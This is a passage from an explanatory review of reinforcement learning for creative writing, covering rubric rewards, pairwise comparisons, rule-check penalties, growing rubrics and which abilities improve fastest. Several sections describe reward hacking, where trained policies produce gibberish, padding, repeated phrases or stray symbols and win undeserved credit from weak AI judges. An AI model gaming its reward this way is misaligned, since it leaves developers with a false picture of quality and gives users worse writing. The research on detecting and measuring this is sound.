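GPT-4o-mini scored responses both in training and in the main HealthBench evaluation, so the policy may have gained partly by learning what that judge scores highly. This objection applies less to the multiple-choice result. Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, especially small ones, but those judges had to tell a doctor-approved answer from a deliberately altered copy. On creative writing, Chen, Dong and colleagues found that a rubric hardly helped.

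### Comparing a story with its sibling

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) replaces scores with comparisons. The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt, 16 for example, and the program picks one at random as a temporary reference. A generative reward model compares each response with this reference by writing criteria suited to the prompt, then a critique, then a score for each text. A response gets an advantage of +1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise.

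Suppose the policy writes four library-book stories and the reward model ranks them consistently. If the second-best story is the reference, the best gets +1 and the other two get −1. If the weakest is the reference, the other three all get +1. When each story's scores are averaged over the other three as references, the stories get +1, +1/3, −1/3 and −1, from best to worst. Each story's average advantage depends only on how many of the others it beats.

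The size of the difference between two stories has no effect, so low reward variance no longer slows training. But a near-random verdict on two similar stories counts as much as an obvious one.

A random reference may also be much better or worse than the other responses to the same prompt, so that nearly all of them get the same advantage. Jia and colleagues drop a prompt when at least 13 of its 16 responses get the same advantage. They considered using a good response from an earlier stage of training as the reference, but the policy would soon surpass it. Li and colleagues also use a random response from the same group as the reference in their storytelling work. *Writing-RL* (2025) instead requires the policy to beat a high-quality reference text. AI judges tend to favour the first text, so it always shows them the policy's response second. This makes winning harder and avoids a second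 comparison with the order reversed.

*UniCreative* (2026) argues that comparisons reduce the variance caused by some prompts being harder than others. That is a weak argument against using scores in GRPO, which already subtracts the average for each prompt. Jia and colleagues' results give some support to its other argument, that comparisons reduce reward hacking such as a bias towards long texts. They trained a pre-trained model and an already fine-tuned one with each kind of reward.

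| Starting model and reward | WritingBench | Alibaba's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, no further training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Pre-trained, single scores | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pre-trained, comparisons | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned, no further training | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned, single scores | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned, comparisons | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The policy that scored highest on WritingBench, a public writing benchmark, had begun to produce gibberish. It scored much lower on Alibaba's own test, which uses a reward model trained on human preferences for the test prompts. Its responses were about 45 percent longer than those of the policy trained on comparisons. Explanations of why the text met the user's request made up 22 percent of the length of its responses, compared with less than 5 percent for the other policy.

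The evidence from human judges is weaker. They compared the fine-tuned models' responses to 166 prompts. They judged the model trained on comparisons better than the original on 47 prompts, worse on 13 and about equal on 106. Against the model trained on single scores, they judged it better on 28 and worse on 18, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment changed both the reward model and the training rule, so we can't tell which one helped. The reward model's accuracy doesn't explain the gain, since the one that compares texts picked the preferred text in 57.5 percent of creative-writing pairs, while the single-score one did so in 64.7 percent.

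### Combining a writing score with a rule check

Some requirements in a writing request, such as a word limit, are clear even when the quality of the prose is subjective. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks these requirements to prevent well-written responses from earning a reward when they break the rules. A Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on 200,000 human comparisons, scores the writing. A second language model lists the prompt's constraints and checks whether the response meets all of them. If the response fails any, the program subtracts a penalty $\delta$ from its writing score.

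The penalty has to be large enough to give every rule-breaking response a negative advantage. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ responses break a rule, and the best of those $k$ has a score of $r_{\max}$. After the penalty, that response must be at least a margin $\gamma$ below the new group mean:

$$r_{\max}-\delta\;\le\;\frac{\sum_i r_i-k\delta}{n}-\gamma$$

Solving for $\delta$ gives

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{n(r_{\max}+\gamma)-\sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

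Suppose three library-book stories score 8, 7 and 4, and the first exceeds a 300-word limit. With a margin of 1, the penalty is $(3\times 9-19)/2=4$. The scores become 4, 7 and 4, with a mean of 5, so the long story ties with the weakest one and only the second story gets a positive advantage. If all three stories broke the limit, $n-k$ would be zero and no penalty could work, so the method skips such prompts.

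The table gives the results for a 32-billion-parameter model. The last two columns measure how well it followed instructions.

| Reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Rule check only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

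When the writing score was the only reward, responses grew to over 1,400 tokens on average and followed instructions less well. One test prompt asked for a doctor's reply to a grateful patient and specified the exact opening and closing sentences of the body. The policy trained on the writing score wrote a warm letter but left out the required opening. The policy trained on the average of the two rewards included both required sentences but put formulaic text between them.

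WritingBench is poor evidence of quality, since it gave its top score to gibberish in Jia and colleagues' study. In a human evaluation of 200 prompts, RLMR won 45.5 percent of comparisons with the writing-score policy and 33.5 percent of those with the averaged-reward policy. Ties don't count as wins, so a win rate below half can still be an advantage. The RLMR paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75 percent, which matches neither result. The penalty removes the need to choose how many points of prose quality should equal a broken word limit, but the judgement of the prose itself still comes from a single score.

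### A rubric that grows during training

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) combines a rubric with pairwise comparisons and adds to the rubric during training. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and training uses no human labels or stronger model.

This kind of self-training works only if the model is better at recognising good stories than at writing them, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. To test for the gap, the researchers had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write several stories for each prompt and choose the best by comparing every pair. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model.

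For two stories of quality $Q$ and $Q'$, the average gain from letting the judge choose is

$$\text{Gap}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|Q-Q'|\,\big(q-\tfrac12\big)\big]$$

where $q$ is the probability that the judge picks the better story. If the two differ by 0.2 and the judge is right 60 percent of the time, the gain is 0.02. The paper proves that, for a small idealised update, training on win rates improves the policy in proportion to this gap. Improvement therefore stops if the policy's stories no longer differ in quality or the judge is reduced to guessing. If the judge tends to choose the worse story, training lowers quality.

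The reward for criterion $m$ is the share of its siblings that a response beats:

$$R_i^{(m)}=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}y^{(m)}_{i\succ j}$$

where $G$ is the number of responses and $y^{(m)}_{i\succ j}$ is 1 if the judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$ on that criterion. With eight stories, one that beats five of its seven siblings on plot gets about 0.71.

Training starts with a single criterion, whether the story follows the prompt. The program adds another every 100 steps until there are 13, moving through plot, character and tension to voice and finally originality. The newest criterion has half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. At step 450, for instance, "show, don't tell" has a weight of 1/2 and the four earlier criteria have 1/8 each. Once all 13 are in use, each of the 12 older criteria has a weight of only 1/24.

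Motwani and colleagues give a statistical reason for judging each criterion separately. Suppose a judge considers everything at once and gives one criterion a weight of $\alpha$. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that it prefers the first story is

$$p=\sigma(\alpha\Delta+Z)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the stories on that criterion, $Z$ is the effect of everything else and $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely a verdict reveals $\Delta$, is $\alpha^2p(1-p)$. With 13 equally weighted criteria and closely matched stories, an overall verdict provides only about 1/169 as much information about plot as a verdict on plot alone. Separate verdicts on all 13 criteria cost 13 times as many comparisons, so for the same number of comparisons the advantage is about thirteenfold. The cost is still considerable, because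 eight stories form 28 pairs, and comparing each pair on 13 criteria takes 364 verdicts per prompt.

### How much the growing rubric adds

The researchers tested the comparisons and the growing rubric separately. FictionBench measures how often GPT-5.2 picks a trained model's story over the original model's. In the LechMazur benchmark, a model must write a short story that includes ten required elements, and GPT-5.2 scores the story on 18 questions.

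| Training | FictionBench win rate | LechMazur score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.0 |
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 80.3 |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | 82.0 |
| Growing rubric, absolute scores | 55.7% | 79.6 |
| Growing rubric, comparisons (full method) | 73.9% | 80.9 |

Most of the gain on FictionBench came from comparisons. Adding the growing rubric raised the win rate by another 4 points, but that could be chance. Each win rate is based on 40 pairs of stories. GPT-5.2 judged each pair seven times, which reduces the judge's random error, but the choice of stories still leaves a standard error of about 7 points. The full method's larger lead over the fixed rubric with absolute scores is less likely to be chance. Over five training runs, the full method reached an average of about 75 percent, while the fixed rubric levelled off between 55 and 65 percent.

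On LechMazur, the full method scored only 0.6 points more than the fixed rubric with absolute scores, and the fixed rubric with comparisons scored higher than both. On another benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the full method's stories to those of the original model 59.2 percent of the time, but gave them slightly lower marks (40.0 against 40.8). The order of the criteria didn't seem to matter. Three random orders scored 73.9, 79.6 and 81.0 percent on FictionBench, at least as high as the planned progression from basic skills to style.

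In the human study, three professionals with creative writing experience each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote each story. They preferred the full method's story to the original model's 70.5 percent of the time. All three agreed on 70.8 percent of pairs, with a kappa of 0.55, which is good agreement for fiction. This is much stronger evidence than the 40 pairs on FictionBench, but it only shows that the method improved a small model. No human rater compared its stories with those from the fixed rubric, so the evidence that the method beats fixed rubrics comes only from AI judges.

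The fixed rubric was also a general one for all prompts, and Gunjal and colleagues had found general rubrics weaker than prompt-specific ones. On HealthBench, where prompt-specific rubrics were available, using them raised the original model's score by 13.5 percent. The full method raised it by 14.6 percent and the growing rubric with absolute scores by 13.4 percent, so comparisons added little there. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can give a meaningful absolute score for whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but not for whether a story has a clear plot. If so, comparisons are most useful when the signal is ambiguous.

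### When the reward rises and the writing gets worse

Motwani and colleagues summarise *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) as showing that the reward used in training keeps rising while true quality falls. They found the same pattern in fiction when they trained policies on one criterion, such as plot coherence, for 200 steps. The policies kept improving on the criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Motwani and colleagues therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps.

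Training on the whole fixed rubric with absolute scores had a similar result. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. The stories repeated phrases more often, and some contained stray symbols. In one, "\_\_+#" replaced the length of time a journalist had covered small-town oddities. With the full method, repetition fell below the original model's level. Adding a KL penalty, the usual restraint on reward hacking, did not help. It lowered the full method's win rate on FictionBench to 50.5 percent, so it apparently prevented the improvement as well.

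A rising rubric score can be misleading if the judge misapplies the rubric or the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the responses against the same rubrics.

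### Errors by the judge

To measure judging errors, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the policy had just begun to satisfy, according to the training judge. They calculated what share of these new credits the whole panel rejected, weighted by the criteria's weights:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

where $N$ is 1 for a new credit and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. With the weak judge, the rate on medical questions rose from 39 percent early in training to 65 percent, and on science questions from 63 to 75 percent. By the end, most of what the policy appeared to be learning was how to get credit it didn't deserve. With the stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend.

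The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used for both training and evaluation. Policies trained against it improved at first. The medical policy's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained against the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36 percent of the mistakes, a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something that the response never stated. In 29 percent, it accepted a point that was only loosely related to the criterion. Judges would often make such mistakes with criteria for fiction. If a rubric asks for an ending that is surprising and follows from earlier events, a judge might accept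 one in which a librarian turns out to be the man's long-lost sister, just because it is surprising.

A developer can detect the decline without a panel. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the program compares how probable those responses are without and with the rubric:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{|o|}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x,C)\Big]$$

averaged over many responses, where $o$ is the response, $|o|$ its length in tokens and $C$ the rubric. On average the gap is negative, and it approaches zero as the policy comes to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written with it. Within each run, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores. It peaked within 100 steps of them, while the weak judge's reward was still rising at or near the end of training. For stories, this could indicate when a policy has stopped learning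 the rubric, but not whether the rubric describes good stories.

### Winning on the rubric and losing overall

A more accurate judge can't make up for important omissions in a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the original model with the medical policy trained using the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it was given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it wasn't.

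On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Overall quality fell by 1.02. The decline was about twice as large with a weak judge, so better judging helps. But even the best of the four main runs lost to its original model in most comparisons made without a rubric.

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90 percent of the weight was on things a response should include, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and less than 9 percent was on things to avoid or on whether claims were true. With that weighting, a policy can earn credit by adding material and lose little when the additions are wrong or tedious. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of other criteria they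 met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

This explanation rests on correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by retraining the policy with a more balanced rubric. AI models also made all the comparisons, each setting had only one training run, and none of the tasks was creative. But a similar imbalance seems just as likely in rubrics for fiction. Rubric writers can easily ask for sensory detail, dialogue and an engaging first line, but would find it much harder to list every way a story can be dull. A policy could then earn credit for sensory detail by putting the smell of old paper into every library scene.

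### Exclamation marks and tone

Human evaluators work under similar rules. In her newsletter, Jasmine Sun describes a "Writing Evaluator" for Scale AI, the company behind both *Rubrics as Rewards* and the study of rubric hacking. The evaluator had to count exclamation marks to assess tone and grade fan fiction for its "factuality".

Counting exclamation marks gives a clear signal, since any two evaluators should get the same number. But suppose an evaluator is comparing two stories and prefers the one in which a librarian cries "Forty years!", which she thinks is the best line in either. If the rubric penalises exclamation marks, she has to mark that story down. This teaches the policy to use fewer exclamation marks, but little about when a character should shout. Her preference would have been a more ambiguous signal, but it would have been about the story's tone.

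Sun thinks the difficulty of evaluating writing may be easier to overcome than two other obstacles: good writing isn't a business priority, and it requires experience of life. In her view, AI companies could simply have better-qualified people write the rubrics. That would help with criteria as crude as these, but it may not correct the imbalance Mahmoud and colleagues found. Even in HealthBench, where doctors wrote the rubrics, 76 percent of the weight was on things to include.

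One advantage of a rubric over a single score is that people can see and dispute its criteria. Two editors can argue over whether avoiding clichés should count for more than a good ending, whereas a reward model may give higher scores to stories with similes without anyone noticing until the trained model overuses them. Incomplete criteria can still be useful. In Motwani and colleagues' study, readers preferred the trained model's stories more often overall (70.5 percent) than on any single quality they were asked about (61.5 to 66.5 percent). Training on 13 imperfect criteria evidently improved the stories as a whole, at least compared with those of a weak starting model.

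A developer could find out when that stops being true by keeping the rubric for training and periodically asking readers which story they prefer. With 200 comparisons at each checkpoint, a drop of about 10 points in the win rate would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. At the $7.50 per comparison that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their expert readers, each checkpoint would cost $1,500.

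## Which abilities improve quickly and which slowly

A program can check a model's answers to maths problems against reference answers in seconds, whereas a developer may have to pay readers $1,500 to find out whether a model's prose is still improving. Several prominent AI researchers expect abilities that a program can check to improve fastest, and they mostly seem to be right. But part of the difference between maths and prose arises because progress in prose is so hard to measure.

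### Abilities with a checkable result

In a 2025 blog post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this expectation into a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A Sudoku is much faster to check than to solve, while an essay may take longer to fact-check than to write. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each solution takes seconds to check, many can be checked at once, the result of the check closely matches the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions from better to worse.

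The library-book story fails the first condition because readers disagree about how it should end. An AI judge meets three of the other conditions, since it can score a story in seconds, score thousands at once and rank them, but its scores don't track quality closely enough. Slow checking is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for prose, but readers' disagreements and the judge's errors still are.

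Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument later in 2025, which is excerpted in a reader's collection of his writing, *Note (2025-12-20 06:31)* (2025). He argued that to practise a task, a model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each. Other abilities, in his view, have to come from generalisation or from weaker methods such as imitation. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected AI to do end-to-end coding within one or two years. His remaining doubt, even over long periods, was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as writing a novel.

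Models have improved quickly at mathematics problems with checkable answers. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems of this kind, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best model solved about 5 percent of the original 50 Tier 4 problems in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43.

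However, some of the evidence for the claim comes from a selection effect. Wei remarks that benchmarks that fail his first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular, and Karpathy remarks that benchmarks are verifiable almost by construction. If nearly all benchmarks measure checkable tasks, they will show rapid progress almost only on those tasks. An ability without a good benchmark might be improving just as fast without anyone being able to show it.

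The table compares the signals available for several abilities.

| Ability | What a developer can check | Do people agree on the result? | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | Whether the answer matches a reference | Almost always | Almost nothing |
| Word limits and format | Whether the text obeys the rule | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Imitating an author | How probable the author's own text is | Yes, about that author | Almost nothing |
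| Persuasion | Whether a person donates | Yes | A conversation with a person |
| Research taste | How often other papers cite a paper | Yes, about the count | Years of waiting for a new paper |
| Voice and originality | Which text a reader prefers | Often not | Several minutes of reading |

### No common scale

A gain of 92 points on maths problems can't be directly compared with a gain in prose, because the maths score counts solved problems, while a writing score usually measures how often readers prefer one text to another. The writing score therefore depends on the readers and on the other text. Some of the best evidence on prose comes from the blind test in which trained writers rejected excerpts by prompted models from 2024 nearly three times out of four. Showing how fast prose has improved would require repeating that test on newer models with the same tasks, human excerpts and kind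 of readers.

AI judges are cheaper, and many writing scores come from them, but they may favour the wrong text. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from published computer science papers and had two leading models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, write a replacement of similar length. As judges, the same two models preferred the replacement in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of comparisons. With a rubric that GPT-5.6 had helped design, the replacement scored higher every time. The researchers, most of them at Meta, assumed that the original was better. This is plausible for carefully selected papers, but their measure of the judges' error depends on it.

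They then had a model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for generating rubrics so that the human text would score higher than the model's. The first rubrics were checklists of the paper's content, which rewarded a section for restating the whole paper and penalised the human author for deliberate omissions. Later rubrics rewarded selectivity and economy. On held-out papers, the human text's average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

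The rubrics were designed to separate human from AI text, but they seem to respond to quality and not only to signs of human authorship. GPT-5.6 trailed the human text by 1.39 points on papers that the researchers rated as well written, but by only 0.37 on badly written ones.

Scores depend heavily on the rubric. Li, Jin and colleagues made three sets of rubrics for paper sections and scaled each so that the text by human experts scored 10. GPT-5.6 scored 8.5, 11.5 and 9.4, so it beat the experts on only the second set. Because of this variation, the researchers rank models by their lowest score.

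With that caution, the scores are some evidence of whether newer models write better. The table shows scores for three successive versions of Claude Opus, with GPT-5.6 as the judge.

| Model | Paper sections | Story continuations | Wikipedia sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.1 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Human text | 10 | 10 | 10 |

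Opus 5.5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on all three tasks, but only the Wikipedia score rose with each version. Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on stories. The story and Wikipedia tests used only 60 passages each, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

### Grammar, length and countable habits

Some of the abilities involved in writing prose are as easy to check as arithmetic. Models have nearly mastered grammar. Even Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*, an essay that calls AI prose lifeless, finds nothing wrong with its grammar. Li, Jin and colleagues found that strong models could also stay within about 15 percent of a target length, though the models tended to spend a lot of their reasoning on counting words.

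Other habits of style, such as sentence length, paragraphing and punctuation, can also be counted. The same researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to continue stories from public-domain books. In one version, the reward was an AI judge's score on the learned rubrics. In another, they multiplied that score by a second reward from a short program, which measured how closely about a dozen surface features matched those of the author's own continuation.

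| Feature | Author's text | Before training | Rubric reward | Rubric and code rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
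| Rubric score | 10 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training on the rubric alone doubled sentence length, from too short to much too long. The code reward brought sentence length, paragraphs and semicolons most of the way back to the levels in the authors' own writing. It hardly changed the number of question and exclamation marks, and word variety fell slightly further.

The rubric score was 8.2 with or without the code reward. The AI judge apparently didn't penalize sentences ten words longer than the author's, or reward the policy for shortening them. A program can therefore correct habits that an AI judge doesn't penalize. But there is no evidence that the correction made the stories better, since the score didn't change and no reader compared the two versions. The targets came from old books, which may explain the semicolons. A developer who wanted contemporary prose would have to choose other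 authors.

### Sentences that are hard to read

Training can also introduce unintended habits. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) counted constructions that earlier psychological research had linked to slower or harder reading. These included inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one ("The excuse ate his courage"), stacked nouns ("library card renewal desk") and clauses that leave out an optional "that" ("the excuse he rehearsed"). The paper also counted pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a reference collection of human text.

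All nine recent models in the study used inanimate subjects of this kind, and rare word combinations, more often than comparable human text did. The researchers compared chat responses with film and television subtitles, coding responses with posts from a question-and-answer site, and essays with student essays. Subtitles are a rather poor match for a conversation with a chatbot. To separate wording from content, the researchers also translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. Most of the constructions became less common, which suggests that the models had used them in place of simpler alternatives.

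Translation software prefers common wording, so human text would probably also lose some unusual phrases when translated the same way. But this can't fully explain the change, because text from two older Llama models and the pre-trained version of Olmo, an open model, changed much less. Within the Olmo family, the overuse of rare combinations grew from the pre-trained version to the one trained to follow instructions, and again to the reasoning version, which suggests that something in the later training contributes to it.

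Clark and colleagues suspect that models may learn to pack more into fewer words, making their text harder to read, because training on maths and code rewards correct answers and long texts take more compute. To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO to turn structured data into English sentences, and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. Every sentence had a short and a long version with the same meaning, for instance one that left out the word "that" and one that included it.

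Without a KL penalty, any length penalty made the model leave out "that" more than 98 percent of the time, whereas people include or omit it depending on context. The habit spread to similar constructions that weren't in the model's training, but to only one of four unrelated constructions. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar. It doesn't show that a length penalty caused the habits of the leading models, whose training is mostly secret.

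Developers may be able to reverse the trend. The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of these difficult features, and in eight the error ranges didn't overlap. Clark and colleagues take this as an improvement, though their main results include no test on readers. One such test would be to time people as they read. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) notes that longer reading times generally go with harder text, though they measure effort only indirectly.

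### Imitation, voice and originality

Imitation of a named author improves more slowly than these countable habits but faster than voice in the broader sense. The author's text defines the target and provides a dense signal, and fine-tuning on a single author's works was enough to make trained writers prefer AI excerpts to human ones. Wei points out that an answer key prepared in advance makes a slow check quick. An author's collected works do something similar for imitation, but a new voice has no existing text to serve as a key.

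The best-known complaints about AI fiction concern this part of writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* discusses a post by the blogger nostalgebraist about stories by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Nostalgebraist calls the stories' main fault the "eyeball kick", a phrase from the poet Allen Ginsberg meaning a flashy effect that impresses at first sight. In one example, a woman's shadow unspools from her feet and coils beneath the kitchen table like a serpent made of smoke. Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, also complain that the models reuse a few dozen generic images, such as echoes, whispers and heartbeats, and repeatedly pair something abstract with something concrete.

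These critics are attentive readers who selected their own examples, so their criticism doesn't establish how often such phrases occur or how many readers dislike them. The essay's explanation is a guess that R1 and an experimental OpenAI fiction model learned easy tricks that impressed annotators who had little training. It compares this with school examinations in Kenya, where, according to a writer who took them, pupils memorised lists of "wow words" because markers rewarded a wide vocabulary. Such reward hacking seems plausible, but nobody has traced the smoke and the serpents to particular ratings.

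The reward signal makes repetition likely because it doesn't measure how much a response resembles the policy's other responses. An annotator comparing two stories about a library book may like a description of the smell of old paper in one of them. She can't know that the same smell appears in hundreds of the policy's other stories, so the image can keep winning comparisons long after it would bore a regular reader.

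### How variety disappears

Another proposed cause is that raters favour familiar text. Suppose an ending's reward is its true quality $q(y)$ plus a small bonus for being the sort of text a pre-trained model would expect:

$$r(y)=q(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ gives

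$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

The exponent is greater than 1, so probable texts become more probable even when they are no better. Suppose the reference model ends 75 percent of its stories with a reconciliation and 25 percent with restraint, and the endings are equally good. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, the odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, and the policy writes a reconciliation 90 percent of the time. The bias that causes this shift is a reward difference of only 0.11 points between the two endings. It adds to the separate effect that lets a 60 percent majority take over nearly all of a policy's output.

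Models can lose variety even without biased raters, though. No person rated anything in Clark and colleagues' experiment, and the length penalty still removed nearly all the variation between sentences with and without "that". Without the length penalty, the two versions earned the same reward, but in runs that also had no KL penalty, the share of short versions ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Some runs had settled on one wording by accident, presumably because an early lead for one version made it appear in more of the rewarded responses, which increased its lead.

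In the story experiment, the share of distinct words within a passage fell slightly under the rubric reward, from 0.58 to 0.55. Testing whether a policy's stories also come to have the same plots and endings requires comparing many stories for the same prompt.

### Persuasion and research taste

Persuasion suggests that a subjective ability can improve quickly without clear agreement about quality if its outcome can be counted. People can argue about which charity appeal is better, but a researcher can count who gives. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

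This comparison of how well the systems persuade shows that an ability without an agreed standard can reach a high level. It doesn't establish that they learned to persuade from counted outcomes, and they may have picked up much of the skill from ordinary text.

Writing, like persuasion, has outcomes that can be counted. A public library could record how many visitors read a generated story to the end, and a reward model trained on Reddit upvotes could usually pick the more popular of two stories. Persuasion means changing what someone thinks or does, so a donation is close to the goal itself. Reading to the end is a less direct sign of good writing, since a visitor may read on only to learn how the plot turns out. Prose seems to improve slowly partly because critics don't accept popularity as the measure of its quality.

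Citation counts are the obvious measure of research taste, the ability to choose questions worth pursuing. A developer could train a reward model to pick the more cited of two older papers from the same field and year, then use it to score a policy's ideas. The labels would be clear and plentiful, but they would also reflect fashion and the authors' reputations. New ideas have no citations yet, so the policy would be trained on predicted citations instead of actual counts.

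Li, Jin and colleagues examined current research taste more directly. They had an AI agent, running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, design a benchmark for other research agents over ten rounds. After each round, the agent saw other models' scores and AI judges' assessments of the design. A good benchmark had to be both valid and hard, so low scores were a good sign. The researchers then gave the best version of each benchmark to Claude Opus 5.

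| Human direction | Benchmark | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent's own choice | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Judging replies to peer reviewers | 83.1 |
| Detailed plan and sources | Judging replies to peer reviewers | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 |
| Detailed plan and sources | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 84.4 |

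Without human direction, the agent produced a test that barely distinguished strong models, even though it could see the scores. A detailed plan from a person helped far more than a one-sentence aim. The exact gaps mean little, because the result without direction comes from a single run, each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the benchmarks covered different subjects. The experiment doesn't contradict Wei's claim, which is about training, because the agent used the scores as feedback but wasn't trained on them.

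### Other reasons prose may be slow

There are several possible explanations, besides the nature of the reward signal, for why some abilities improve more slowly than others. One is that laboratories have other priorities. *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) quotes Jared Friedman of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who claims that current models write more robotically than those of 2024 and 2025. He says laboratories will always choose coding over style, and that the rewards that improve code flatten a model's voice.

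Friedman was inviting start-ups to apply for funding, and the quoted announcement gives no data. The Olmo results support part of his claim, as do Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, in which a creative-writing score fell after training on programming. But he also calls the decline structural, which is harder to reconcile with the change from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

Laboratories' priorities are hard to separate from the quality of the reward signals. Karpathy writes that in 2025 training on verifiable rewards took over computing power originally meant for pre-training, because it gave more ability for the money. He thinks these rewards can support much longer training because models can't easily game them. By contrast, models trained on a single writing criterion produced their best stories after about 100 steps. A laboratory may therefore invest in coding because coding has a good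 reward signal, and coding then improves faster because of both the signal and the investment.

Product and safety decisions may also make prose worse. A company that sells one assistant to everybody has reason to give it an even, inoffensive voice, and a model trained never to be cruel may write weak villains. None of the experiments here isolates this effect. The author imitations suggest that models have some writing ability that their default voice doesn't show, since cheap fine-tuning was enough to change how trained writers judged the prose of GPT-4o, an ordinary commercial assistant. But fine-tuning both adds examples and overrides the assistant's manner, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

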